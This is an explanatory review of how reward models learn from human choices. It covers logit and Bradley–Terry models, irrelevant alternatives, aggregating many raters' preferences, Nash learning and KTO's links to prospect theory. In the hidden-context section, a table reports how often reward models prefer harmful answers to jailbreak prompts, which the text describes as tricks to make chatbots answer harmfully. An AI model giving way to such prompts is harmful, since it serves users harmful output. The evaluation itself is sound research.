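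Near copies also distort what a robot learns. Using the logit rule, it learns too little from a demonstration that has many similar alternatives and too much from one that has few. Bobu and colleagues examined this with twelve people who guided a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. A program cannot list every possible path, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths. In the laptop task, correcting for similar paths made the inferred preferences vary less between samples of 100 paths or fewer, but made no difference with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the ordinary logit rule gave more consistent results. These results do not show which method was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

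### Options the person never considered

A robot often has to guess what was on the menu. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that almost any human reaction can count as a logit choice once the designer has specified the alternatives:

| What the person does | Alternatives the robot assumes |
|---|---|
| Picks the better of two clips | The two clips |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path the person could have shown |
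| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the person might have given |
| Leaves a room in a certain state | Every state the room could have been in |

The designer also specifies what robot behaviour each alternative stands for. The probability of an alternative is proportional to exp(β × the average reward of that behaviour), where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. For example, switching a robot off stands for the robot staying put. If staying put is worth 0, carrying on is worth −3 and β is 1, the person will switch the robot off 95% of the time. A robot that has been switched off can therefore infer that carrying on was probably worse than staying put.

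The assumed menu also affects how a robot interprets instructions. A robot can obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The robot can work this out only if the menu it assumes the person chose from includes an instruction to stand still.

The paper describes the logit rule as widespread in economics, but none of the authors it cites for this (Bradley and Terry, Luce, and the statistician Robin Plackett) was an economist. It also warns that a robot may assume the wrong set of options and so infer the wrong reward.

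Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, investigated what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the smaller, more expensive one in flashy packaging. Buying it is therefore no evidence of which pack they would prefer. But a robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

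Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong list of possible routes instead of the right one:

| Who had the best route on their list | How the lists differed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Robot's list was too short | 0.04 |
| Both | Robot's list was too long | −0.04 |
| Both | Each had routes the other lacked | −0.001 |
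| Only the robot | Robot's list was too long | 0.228 |
| Only the robot | Each had routes the other lacked | 2.059 |

The top two rows cancel exactly because swapping the lists turns one case into the other. The median loss was zero in every row, so the high average in the bottom row comes from a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. In such cases, the person's choice can be the worst route on the robot's list. For example, someone who can choose only between two bad routes through lava takes the slightly better one. If every other route on the robot's list is safer, the robot infers that the person likes lava.

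Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure which options a person chose from should err towards assuming a long list. That would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already complete and the shopper's had only one item. Marketing researchers have long tried to estimate which options a buyer actually considers, which they call the consideration set. Freedman and colleagues cite 24 works, none of them from that literature.

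### Why pairs hide the problem

Developers of language models could mostly ignore these difficulties because they trained on pairs. Liu and colleagues still present pairs as the standard form of data in their April 2026 survey. Under IIA, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options are added or removed, so pairs can test it only indirectly. If IIA held for every menu, the odds of A against C would equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. People's choices between pairs can fit this equation even if their choices from larger menus violate IIA.

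*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a system guesses somebody's favourite pet by answering "dog", "cat" or "feline". If half of people prefer dogs and the rest do not care whether a cat is called "cat" or "feline", choices between any two answers split evenly. Equal rewards fit these pairwise choices perfectly, but they imply that "dog" will get a third of the choices when all three answers are available, whereas it will get half.

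The error can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like long ones, and a menu contains two short answers and one long one. The raters who like short answers split evenly between the two, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the long answer higher than each short one by log(40/30), or 0.29. A model fitted to pairs of one short and one long answer would score the short answer higher by log(60/40), or 0.41.

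Xu and colleagues reproduced this with a real reward model. They used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", to which GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters and was instructed to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. When each menu had one answer from each model, the trained reward model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. When each menu had one concise answer and three informative ones, the simulated raters still chose an informative answer about 70% of the time, but the reward model usually scored the concise answer higher, so its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50%.

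The researchers built the violation of IIA into this experiment by giving the raters two opposing tastes, so it does not show how often real raters cause such reversals. But some early work on language models, such as Ziegler and colleagues' project, used menus of four. Under Xu and colleagues' theorem, a popular kind of output gets the lower reward if its share of raters' choices is smaller than its share of the menu. If a language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, that kind makes up 66% of the outputs on menus of four that contain both kinds, so it would get the lower reward even if 60% of raters preferred it.

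Xu and colleagues mention splitting each choice into pairs as a possible remedy. Whether this works depends on what raters report. In the example with two short answers, a rater who names only the best answer shows only that it beats the other two. Each short answer then beats the long one 30 times for every 40 losses, so the error remains. If raters rank all three answers, each short answer beats the long one 60 times for every 40 losses, and the error disappears. Ouyang and colleagues' raters ranked all the outputs they saw, so InstructGPT's method avoids this particular error.

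Some training methods can misrepresent preferences even when people compare only pairs. Xu and colleagues also examined inclusive learning, which treats the probability that a language model gives to a text as that text's strength in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose 60% of people prefer a brief idea that the model can phrase in 10 ways, and 40% prefer a long one that it can phrase in 100 ways. The model makes each brief phrasing 1.5 times as likely as each long one, but there are ten times as many long phrasings, so it expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Standard RLHF avoids this because it multiplies each phrasing's weight by its probability under the original model, and the probabilities of an idea's phrasings add up to the idea's original probability.

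### What a third option reveals

Econometricians had dealt with near copies by letting the noise on different options be correlated. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, asked what data would reveal those correlations. They assumed that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, as in a correlated probit model, and proved two results about unlimited data:

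- With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations give exactly the same choice probabilities for every pair.
- Once researchers also know how often people choose each option from every menu of three, only one combination fits, apart from the zero point, the unit and any variation that affects all options equally.

In the pet example, choices between pairs are not enough to detect the correlation between "cat" and "feline". If all three answers have the same average utility, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. The correlation shows only when all three are offered together, because "dog" then gets more than a third of the choices, as the car does against the two buses.

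Menus of three help because they reveal whole rankings. Anyone who prefers "cat" to "dog" either likes "cat" best or ranks "feline" above both. The share who pick "cat" over "dog", minus the share who pick "cat" from all three, is therefore the share who rank "feline" first, "cat" second and "dog" third. The shares of all six rankings then determine the correlations.

In the experiments, a program learned how one person ranked four items and had to predict which of two others that person would prefer. The median accuracies were:

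| Data | Logit | Correlated model, pairs | Correlated model, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, extreme correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Simulated, equal averages, random correlations | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Sushi, ranked in full by every participant | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with at least 100,000 ratings | 62% | 59% | 62% |

The best-of-three model improved greatly on the plain logit for simulated people with strongly correlated tastes, but only slightly for real people. It gained two points on that sushi data set and stayed within a point of the logit on all the other real data. The logit already captures that some items are more popular than others.

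Correlations matter more for choosing a set of options than for predicting a single choice. The best two-item sushi menu under the logit model was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people. Under the best-of-three model, it was tuna and sea urchin, and more people found something they liked on that menu.

Applying the method to language models would be harder. The number of choices the method needs grows with the square of the number of options, because every pair of options has to appear together on enough menus. In RLHF, each combination of prompt and answer is a separate option, so a program would have to predict most correlations from the text.

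### Replacing scores with a contest

Correlated normal utilities still rule out cycles like those of Tversky's students, because the option with the higher average wins most comparisons. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replaced individual scores with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer to the second. They then trained the language model to play a game in which two players each submit an answer, and each player's payoff is the probability that their answer is preferred. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time.

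Suppose people prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks the answers by their total wins, which puts C first. A system that maximises the fitted reward will therefore always answer C, even though people usually prefer B to C. If two systems instead compete to give the preferred answer, the equilibrium strategy is to answer A with probability 2/7, B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 1/7. Any of the three answers wins half the time against this mixture.

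The scores also depend on which comparisons raters made. With no comparisons of A and C, the Bradley–Terry model would put A first. Munos and colleagues give this sensitivity as a second reason to use a preference model, which can record each pair's result separately. But if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the answer with the highest reward beats every other answer, and either method will lead a system free to give any answer to choose that one.

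During training, the language model writes one answer, and a blend of its current and original versions writes the other. The reward is the preference model's estimate, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) identifies the resulting solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In the standard form of this equilibrium, players choose by the logit rule, so the rule that earlier described the rater now describes the language model.

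Munos and colleagues tried several versions on summaries, with another language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best version to ordinary RLHF 60% of the time, but preferred a version trained only against the original model just 15% of the time. They say they meant the experiment to illustrate the method, not to prove it superior. The best version also beat every other system in the test, so the judge's preferences had a clear winner among whole systems, although they may still have been cyclic among individual summaries.

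*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) offers a compromise called the general preference model, which gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, answer i gets two numbers, a(i) and b(i), and the log odds that answer 1 beats answer 2 are

a(1) × b(2) − a(2) × b(1).

If b is 1 for every answer, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the reward. If three answers are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next 70% of the time, which makes a cycle. Scores can get at most two of those three comparisons right. The paper reports that language models trained this way learned cyclic preferences that a Bradley–Terry model could not represent. In May 2026, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* built on this model by separating the cyclic part of preferences from the part scores can represent, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* applied the game to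 diffusion models, which often generate images.

Papers in this branch of the field cite the older disputes. Munos and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiment, and the EGPO paper cites Kenneth May's 1954 work on intransitive preferences. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) traces the equilibrium to the minimax winner, studied from 1965 onwards, and to the von Neumann winner in research on dueling bandits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues with introducing the idea to RLHF.

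Without scores, a preference model can judge an answer only by comparing it with another. If preferences are cyclic, the equilibrium is a random mix of answers, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. The payoffs also measure how often people prefer an answer, not how strongly, so Whitfill and Slocum's objection to scores still applies. Whether giving up scores is worth these drawbacks depends on how common cycles are. The evidence that individuals reliably have cyclic preferences is weak, and cycles more likely come from pooling people whose preferences are consistent but differ from each other's.

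### Decoys and the order of answers

Like models with correlated utilities, preference models cannot represent the decoy effect that Huber and colleagues found. A preference model takes only two answers as input, so the preference it predicts between them cannot depend on a third.

Raters may still see decoys. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters several outputs at once, and some were presumably slightly worse versions of others. Splitting a ranking into pairs discards the record of what else the rater saw. A direct test would show some raters only two answers, and show others the same two plus a third that is slightly worse than one of them. Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-4 as the judge. Adding two informative answers did not change GPT-4's overall split between informative and concise answers, but the added answers were near copies of a good answer, not inferior versions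 of it.

Order effects are easier to detect because they can appear when raters compare only two options. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and being shown first adds 0.5 to an option's apparent reward. Raters then pick A 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. Showing each order equally often gives an average of 72%, close to the 73% that the rewards alone imply. If A always came first, the reward model would estimate the difference in reward as 1.5 instead of 1.

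## One reward function for many people, 2022 to 2026

A typical reward model is trained on judgments from dozens of raters but gives each answer a single score. Economists would first estimate how tastes vary between people, for instance with mixed logit, and then treat adding up different people's utilities as a separate ethical decision that needs its own defence. Standard RLHF combines the two steps by fitting one function to all the raters' choices.

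### Group rankings and summed utilities

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. Many economists came to agree, and in 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked what a group could decide from rankings alone. Majority voting can fail. If three people rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Arrow proved that the trouble is general. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

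- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. (Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns group rankings, whereas Luce's axiom concerns the odds of choices.)
- No single person's preferences always settle the group's ranking.

John Harsanyi reached a more hopeful result in 1955 by starting from preferences over gambles. Suppose that each person's preferences and the group's preferences all obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights. Each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, so even equal weights are meaningless until somebody puts the utilities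 on a common scale. Harsanyi argued that people compare utilities all the time, by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. Amartya Sen and other critics replied that a utility inferred from gambles need not measure how well off anyone is.

### How pooling became standard

Christiano's team used the logit rule to describe a person who sometimes makes mistakes, and OpenAI kept the rule in later projects, for which it hired dozens of raters. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, objects that random-utility models treat all disagreement as noise around a truth that everyone shares. This describes Thurstone's interpretation better than McFadden's, in which the noise includes lasting differences between people. Kallus still uses McFadden's interpretation, treating the noise as variation in individuals' valuations around a common mean.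 Even on this interpretation, one reward function can only summarise the population, like the representative consumer in older demand equations.

In 2022, the InstructGPT team doubted that one system could satisfy everyone and suggested training models that could adapt to particular groups. From late 2023, theorists worked out what a single reward function represents when it is fitted to many people's preferences. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF in October 2023, and a more specific result followed in December.

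### A majority that loses

Suppose that 51 of 100 people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. Everyone compares every pair, and a program fits a Bradley–Terry model to the 300 results:

| Comparison | Result | Share for the first answer in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51 to 49 | 33% |
| A against C | 51 to 49 | 69% |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 82% |

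A beats both B and C, but the model ranks B first, with a reward 0.71 higher than A's. B won 149 comparisons, against 102 for A and 49 for C. Ranking options by total wins is equivalent to the voting rule known as the Borda count.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that answers with higher scores always have more wins when raters compare all pairs equally often and the model can give any answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it must also have more actual wins.

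The example breaks Arrow's condition about pairs, since A would come first without C. It also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 51 people who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, the totals become 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, and A comes first. A larger majority can also lose. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people like blue best, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6.

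Whether B is the wrong answer depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose the 51 value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the 49 value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. B's average is then 0.95 and A's is 0.51. But if the 51 value B at 0.1, and the 49 value C at 0.9 and A at 0.8, with the other values unchanged, A's average is 0.90 and B's is 0.54. The rankings are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only rankings can always find the answer with the highest average.

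### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly harms those who need the money.

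Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that rewards fitted to pooled comparisons rank answers by average utility if people's utilities vary around each answer's average independently and with the same distribution for every answer. Advice about the Pell Grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about most other advice. They also showed that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot reveal which answer has the highest average utility.

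Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. One version estimates a mean and a spread for each answer, which amounts to Thurstone's law with a separate amount of noise for each stimulus. They tested the idea on data from Anthropic, for which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward models did not know which instruction a rater had followed. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

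| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by near-worst score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

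The distribution helped only when paired with a cautious rule that ranked each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. The disagreement in these data came from the instructions, so the test does not show how well the method handles raters with different values.

### Axioms for reward learning

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applied two conditions from voting theory to reward learning. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets a higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking, the rewards follow that ranking. The rewards in the example of 51 and 49 people violate the majority condition, because they don't follow the majority's ranking of A, B, C. They satisfy Pareto optimality, as the Borda count always does.

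The main theorem concerns rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, like McFadden's utility for a freeway route. For such rewards, fitting with Bradley–Terry or a broad family of similar loss functions can violate both conditions, even if each person's preferences are weighted sums of the same features.

An example adapted from the proof shows how a fitted reward can contradict a preference that every rater shares. Answer A has a length of 2 and an accuracy of 1, B has 1 and 1, and C has 0 and 0. Sixty raters add length and accuracy together, so they rank the answers A, B, C. Forty care only about brevity and rank them C, B, A. Raters therefore split 60 to 40 on every pair, and the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, 0.27 apart. The only weights that produce this spacing are 0.27 for length and zero for accuracy. The example then adds a near copy of each answer. C's copy is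 very slightly shorter than C, and its accuracy is higher by twice that difference, so all 100 raters prefer it to C. But such small differences hardly affect the fit, so the weight on accuracy stays close to zero and the copy gets a lower reward than C because it is shorter.

Ge and colleagues designed a method that satisfies both conditions. It ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats in majority votes, as far as a weighted sum of the features allows, and never overrules a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, November 2026) showed that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. The paper restored it for weighted sums by using idealised data, in which the compared answers differ evenly in every direction and always by the same amount.

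These results apply less directly to language models, because developers usually retrain the whole network, including its features, and a large network can separate answers that a short list of features cannot. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that large groups of raters are seldom unanimous, so they instead treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asked why RLHF works so well if it violates these conditions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), they proved that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency when a single person judges each pair. But the majority view on each pair is then just that person's judgment. If a randomly chosen member of the 100 judges each pair in the earlier example, the three labels put A first 26% of the time,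 put B first 49% of the time, and form a cycle the other 25%.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Voting theorists use a ratio called distortion to measure how much average utility can be lost when a method uses rankings instead of utilities. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applied this measure to RLHF. The paper assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which requires the kind of comparison between people that Robbins rejected. It also assumes that each person chooses by the logit rule, with utilities multiplied by a number β that measures how consistent people's choices are.

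Suppose β is 5. Of 100 people, 20 value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80 value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer's average utility is 0.20, and each of the others averages 0.08. The 20 people choose the special answer over a rival 99% of the time and the 80 choose it 38% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly. If each person makes only one comparison, the data don't distinguish the special answer from the rest, and with many answers a method is unlikely to find it by guessing.

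The main theorem generalises this example. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is 2.5 when β is 5. Nash learning, which does without scores, achieves this limit. RLHF does worse. When nothing keeps the system close to the original model, its distortion can be about β for large β, and with a limit on drift it can grow exponentially. This can happen if raters mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C, that the original model hardly ever writes. The fitted rewards are then accurate for comparisons with C but may put A and B in the wrong order, and the limit on drift forces the system to choose between those two.

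A 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, found that such large losses require an extreme mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the original model writes. When the two match, RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. Developers who show raters the model's own outputs nearly meet this condition. But matching does not add missing information. In the example with 20 and 80 people, all the fitted rewards are equal, so RLHF leaves the original model unchanged.

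### Remedies and the data they need

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single pooled function:

| Remedy | Data required |
|---|---|
| A distribution of scores for each answer | Ordinary comparisons, plus assumptions about the distribution's shape |
| A pooled function corrected for disagreement | At least two answers known to come from the same rater |
| A mixture of several reward functions | Rankings of three or more answers, or several answers per rater and further assumptions |
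| A reward function for each person or group | Many answers from each, and a way to recognise users later |

When 73 of 100 raters pick A over B, one answer from each rater is not enough to tell whether they waver or firmly disagree. Asking each rater again would help. If every rater had a 73% chance of picking A each time, only about 61% would repeat their first choice, whereas raters with firm preferences would all repeat theirs. An even split can also mean that raters had no preference but had to choose, a possibility that *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines.

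In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved that anonymous comparisons cannot in general determine the ranking by average reward. Suppose one rater's reward gap between A and B is 3 and another's is −1. The average gap is 1, but their pooled choices favour A only 61% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.45. Linking two answers from each rater makes it possible to estimate how much the gaps vary between raters and partly correct the error.

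If every type of rater judges every pair, a program can recover the average exactly by using only unanimous verdicts. In the example, both raters choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time, so the log odds are 2, the sum of the two gaps. The method works because the odds of independent logit choices multiply, but it discards most of the data. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly and recovers the average must discard every pair on which the types disagree. In a test with simulated raters who wanted long, short or medium answers, the unanimity method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

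Mixture models bring reward learning closest to econometrics. *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses econometric results to show that a few paired comparisons per rater cannot identify how tastes vary, however many raters there are. Rankings of three or more answers can identify this variation. For example, if half of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if raters were spread equally over all six possible rankings. But when raters pick the best of three, nobody picks B in the first population and a third do in the second. The paper's method alternates between estimating each rater's type and refitting a model for each type. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, a 2026 method that averages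 choice probabilities over a learned distribution of sensitivities, as mixed logit does.

Knowing everyone's reward function does not settle how to combine them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes maximising the reward of the worst-off group, so that a majority cannot override a minority. But comparisons do not determine the zero point of any group's rewards, and moving one group's zero point can change which group counts as worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums avoid this problem, and favour the plain average.

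Averaging rewards across people is also a problem, because a logit model measures each person's rewards relative to the size of that person's errors. If two raters care equally about an answer but one chooses more carefully, the careful rater's rewards are larger and count for more in the average. Harsanyi's common scale therefore has to come from information other than the comparisons.

### When one function is enough

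The assumption of a shared truth is reasonable for some tasks. When raters disagree about whether a sum is correct, the disagreement comes from mistakes rather than different values, and pooling their answers cancels some of those mistakes. InstructGPT's reward models also generalized well to new raters, though the new raters were contractors doing the same job.

A shared function can also be preferable when tastes differ. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences, or where a system cannot tell who is using it. A compromise may suit a system that has to give everyone the same answer. In the example of 51 and 49 people, 49 rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, because the people who hold them may want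 something harmful.

Survey data suggest that pooled rankings are often stable. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for groups of respondents on 1,519 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Varying how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking on 20% of the questions and its top option on 9%. But a stable ranking is not necessarily a good summary, because it can still differ from the ranking by average reward.

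Pooling raters' comparisons also sets Harsanyi's weights on each person's utility without anyone choosing them. A rater who completes twice as many comparisons has about twice the influence on the fitted reward function, and a user who never worked as a rater has none.

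## Prospect theory and the replication record, 2011 to 2026

Reward learning borrowed some of its models of people from behavioural research while behavioural researchers were re-testing their own results. Evans and colleagues borrowed hyperbolic discounting, and Kwon and colleagues borrowed prospect theory. From about 2011, psychologists found that many well-known effects shrank or disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiments, and economists started to check their own field's results too.

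### A loss function named after Kahneman and Tversky

The best-known loan came in 2024. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad. Like direct preference optimisation (DPO), it does without a separate reward model and reads the reward from the language model itself:

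r = log(π(answer)/π₀(answer))

where π is the model in training and π₀ the original model. The value of an answer is then

v = λ₊ × σ(β(r − z₀)) if people approved of it, and v = λ₋ × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if they disapproved.

Training maximizes the average of v. Suppose β, λ₊ and λ₋ are all 1, r is 1.2 and the reference point z₀ is 0.2. Then v is σ(1), or 0.73, for an approved answer and 0.27 for a disapproved one. Training raises the probability of approved answers and lowers that of disapproved ones.

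The formula keeps the outline of the 1992 theory but changes nearly every part:

| Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|
| Money won or lost | r, the change in the log probability of the answer |
| Reference point, usually what the person has now | z₀, the average of r over answers the model would now write |
| Power curve with exponent 0.88 | Logistic curve |
| Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains | Separate weights for approved and disapproved answers, both 1 by default |
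| Distorted probabilities | Left out, because people don't see a model's probabilities |

The reference point, z₀, discourages a model from making approved answers more probable by drifting indiscriminately from the original model, because z₀ would rise too and cancel the gain. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so the program estimates it by pairing each question in a small batch with the answer to a different question. People are unlikely to judge an answer against replies to unrelated questions, though Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that people also give too much weight to whatever they have rated recently.

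KTO replaced Tversky and Kahneman's power curve because the curve's exponent made training numerically unstable. Both curves flatten away from the reference point, but KTO's flattens much faster. A fiftyfold increase in a gain reduces the slope of Tversky and Kahneman's curve by 37%. With β at its usual 0.1, the slope of KTO's curve falls by 97% between 1 and 50 units from the reference point, so an answer 50 units away has almost no further influence on training.

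With both weights at 1, KTO has no loss aversion. Raising λ₋ would not add it in prospect theory's sense, because the weights depend on whether people approved of the answer, not on whether r is above or below the reference point. An approved answer with r below z₀ is a loss in prospect theory but still gets the weight for approved answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a closer match to later work. They generally recommend giving approved answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of disapproved ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest that giving disapproved answers more weight may work better.

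The paper's introductory example of loss aversion describes someone who accepts $60 to avoid a gamble that pays $100 with 80% probability and $60 otherwise. It gives the gamble's expected value as $80, but the correct value is $92. The gamble also never pays less than $60, so there is no loss to avoid.

### Results against direct preference optimisation

KTO works well as a training method. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with both methods on the same comparisons, which they split into approved and disapproved answers for KTO. The scores, out of 100, were:

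| Test | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| Questions in several languages (TydiQA) | 36.5 | 31.2 |

In a separate test, hired workers chose between a model's answers and reference answers from the data set, making 214 comparisons for each method. They preferred the KTO model's answer 73% of the time and the DPO model's 62% of the time, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65% and 60%, too close to show which method was better.

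The advantage also depended on the model. When the researchers skipped the usual first stage of imitating good answers, KTO beat DPO on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and the difference was significant for the smallest and largest. They found no significant difference on the Pythia models, which had up to 12 billion parameters.

KTO can also use data that DPO cannot. A company is likely to have many more single ratings than comparisons, and those ratings may be mostly positive or mostly negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the approved answers, raised λ₊ to 13.33 to compensate, and still got better results than with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers soon adapted the method. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applied it to image generation, and *MR-Align* (2025) used it as the starting point for training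 reasoning models to be more factually accurate. Both papers repeat the explanation from prospect theory.

### Whether KTO's success is evidence about people

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs work "in part because they reflect human biases in decision-making". Their strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed one part of the loss formula at a time. Removing the reference point lowered the mathematics and reasoning scores by about 4 points each. Replacing the curve with a straight line lowered the reasoning score from 52.6 to 6.1. These results show that the shape of the loss matters for training, but it may help for reasons unrelated to psychology.

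The same set of experiments varied the balance between the two weights. If resemblance to human judgment made the method work, a weight of about two on bad answers should help:

| Weight on approved answers, with disapproved at 1 | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The setting in the top row is closest to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of loss aversion, and it gave by far the worst reasoning score. Scores for general knowledge and programming hardly changed. DPO also fits the psychological explanation poorly. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that its loss function implies a value curve with the losing answer as the reference point. One unit from that point, the curve is 2.7 times as steep for losses as for gains. DPO is therefore the more loss-averse method, yet it usually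 did worse.

A simpler explanation is that bad labels affect KTO less. Suppose a rater mistakenly approves a terrible answer, and the model rightly assigns it a very low probability. If the answer is 5 units below the reference point after multiplying by β, KTO adjusts the model at less than 3% of its maximum strength. DPO adjusts it at 99% of its maximum strength when the answer labeled better is 5 units below the one labeled worse. Christiano's team had guarded against such mistakes in 2017 by assuming that raters sometimes choose at random, without appealing to prospect theory.

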